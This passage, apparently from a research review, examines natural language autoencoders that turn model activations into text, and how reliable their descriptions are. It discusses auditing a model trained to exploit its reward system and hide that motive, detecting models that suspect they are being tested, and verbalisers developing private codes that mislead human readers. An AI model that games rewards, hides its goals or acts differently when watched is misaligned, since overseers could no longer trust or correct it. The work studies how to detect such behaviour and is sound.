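An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text contains 70% of the information in the activation. To see this, suppose that activations have 4,096 dimensions and follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, meaning that they vary equally and independently in every direction. The Gaussian-decoder bound is then exact, and the smallest amount of information that allows a given FVE is

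(4,096/2) × log₂ [1/(1 − FVE)] bits

For an FVE of 0.7, this is 3,557 bits. But by the data processing inequality, the reconstruction can't contain more information about the activation than the text does, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most 100 × log₂ 150,000, or about 1,720 bits. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the publicly released verbalisers write at most 150 tokens. That raises the limit to about 2,580 bits, still below 3,557.

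Real activations must therefore be easier to describe than an isotropic Gaussian, probably because most of their variance lies in far fewer directions. Suppose that ten directions share 80% of the variance equally and the other 4,086 share the rest. To explain 70% of the total, a description has to recover seven-eighths of the variance in the ten main directions and can ignore the others. This takes 10 × ½ log₂ 8 = 15 bits. The same FVE can therefore correspond to 15 bits or to thousands, depending on how the activations are distributed.

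Like R², FVE gives little weight to details that account for little variance, which might include a person's name or the model's uncertainty about a statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but scored best on four of five tests of its descriptions. They caution that differences between the three models make this comparison hard to interpret.

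### What the descriptions get right

In each of these five tests, the researchers can predict some of what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the whole prompt would probably do well on all five, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing NLAs with each other.

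They also found that many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often correct when they were about general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

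Other tests change the activation and measure the effect on the model's output. In one, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that the reconstructor maps these words to directions that affect the model's choice of rhyme.

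In another test, an AI agent had to work out the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward system. The developers' announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had caused the behaviour. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction score because the researchers knew the correct answer.

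Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know the correct answer when they use NLAs to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. The announcement reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They checked the measure by making prompts more realistic and by pushing the activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing, and it generally moved as expected. They recommend using it only for comparisons, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

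### Whether a good reconstruction requires a true description

Suppose a verbaliser always writes "blue" when the activation represents a red car and "red" when it represents a blue one, and the reconstructor has learned this code. The reconstruction is as good as it would be with the correct words, and the mutual information is the same because swapping two words is invertible. But a person who reads the description gets the colour wrong.

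Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes of this kind in small models trained on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were known exactly. The codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on that verbaliser's output. For the facts affected by a code, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still mattered, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

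The NLAs for larger models show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. They think NLAs would probably develop such codes with enough training, but haven't seen it happen. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a released NLA by having a different model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning. This damaged the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as using the description of an unrelated activation did.

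A different problem with the released NLAs is that the reconstruction barely depends on many of their claims. Dingeto took descriptions from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic, so many of the details probably weren't in the activation.

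Denamganaï measured how well a reconstructor could tell true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the test selected the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation. It selected the original description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a version with one altered claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", it selected the original only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

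This test assumes that the original description is true, even though other studies find that NLAs make many false claims. If the original claim was false, changing it only replaces one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. The result may understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims. But the test also gave the reconstructor an advantage over a human reader, because it could compare each candidate with the real activation.

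In the summer of 2026, other researchers tested how much the result depends on the warm start. They trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another for which they had asked Claude to write false descriptions. After reinforcement learning, the two had almost the same FVE:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
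| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A language model produced the percentages by comparing each claim with the original text. Reinforcement learning made the first NLA less truthful and didn't make the second one truthful. One possible reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which deals with that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn.

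Reinforcement learning removes some kinds of error. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, it disappeared within 100 training steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it used up space without helping the reconstruction. Training gives no incentive to remove a false claim that varies with the activation, since such a claim can help. These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and NLAs for larger models may be more truthful.

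In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second claim or replacing it with a false one would not change the reconstruction score.

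Šekrst and Geld apply this argument to the developers' tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones did. Deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that we would expect these results if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, whether or not the claim is true. They also point out that a model might react to artificial-sounding prompts without believing that it is being tested, and that the NLA measure would change in the same way as if the model did believe it.

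Their argument is right about the reconstruction score, but the NLA's developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, don't rely on that score alone. They acknowledge that the verbaliser might infer things the activation doesn't encode, and that deleting claims from a description gives only a weak check. They advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any finding with another method. They did this when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and the researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated English questions with answers in the original language. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is hardest to get for hidden goals and deception, where auditors need it most.

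As a remedy, Dingeto trains the language model itself so that a linear probe can read certain facts from its activations. An independent probe can then check what the verbaliser writes about those facts. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the probe scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. But researchers have to choose the facts in advance, so the method loses the main advantage of a free-form description.

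### Whether the text only restates the prompt

A verbaliser could also get a good reconstruction score by guessing the prompt and repeating it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods that answer questions about activations. It reconstructed the input text from the activations, then had a language model answer the same questions from that text alone. This worked as well as the original method on half the tasks, so good answers don't show that a method reveals anything beyond the prompt.

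Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs sometimes quote the prompt word for word. The descriptions can't always repeat the whole prompt, because they contain fewer than 500 tokens and many of the prompts are longer. But a description could still consist entirely of facts about the prompt.

With a single deterministic model, we can't use mutual information to find out whether descriptions contain information about the model. Once we know the prompt, the activation is fixed, so the description adds no information about the activation. We have to keep the prompt the same and change the model.

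Torrielli and colleagues did this with 12 models, each fine-tuned from one of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. All the models received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, but they named the correct secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in those prompts, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The difference must come from the activations, because neither the prompt nor the verbaliser had changed.

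The auditing test is less clear on this point because the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the hidden motivation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a way to bring out what the model knows. That is useful to an auditor, but some of the knowledge could have come from the verbaliser's weights rather than from the activation it was describing.

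In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and gave the difference to the verbaliser. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the text was always the same. The NLAs detected a broader kind of harmful fine-tuning better than a baseline that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best methods for comparing two models.

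They also gave the verbaliser vectors that no prompt had produced, so it can't have been restating a prompt. They made these vectors by adding and subtracting the activations of single words to form analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, the descriptions contained the expected answer ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time.

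### Better reconstruction and less useful descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tested NLAs on questions that matter to auditors. Mossing had also worked on the original NLAs. Three of the tests cover facts about a text that the model under study, Qwen3-8B, seems to register but can't report well: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text itself, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

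The descriptions can't contain more information about the author than the text does, but they make more of that information usable by Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, answered far more accurately from the text alone.

Another test measures whether an NLA's description shows why a model gave a wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it chose a wrong answer, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. They then asked a judge to determine from the NLA's description whether the mark had influenced the model. Scores improved early in training but did not rise further with more training or a better NLA. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

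An improved version of the NLA gives the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. In the last 50 training steps, a language model also judged the verbaliser's claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made the claims about the text substantially more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can only check claims against the text, so the reward doesn't directly test claims about what the model is planning or why it gave an answer.

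Bazzani and Mossing also tracked the scores, averaged over 12 runs, during 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All of the scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at identifying when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem, even though their reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace this information with details that help the reconstruction more, such as quotations from the prompt.
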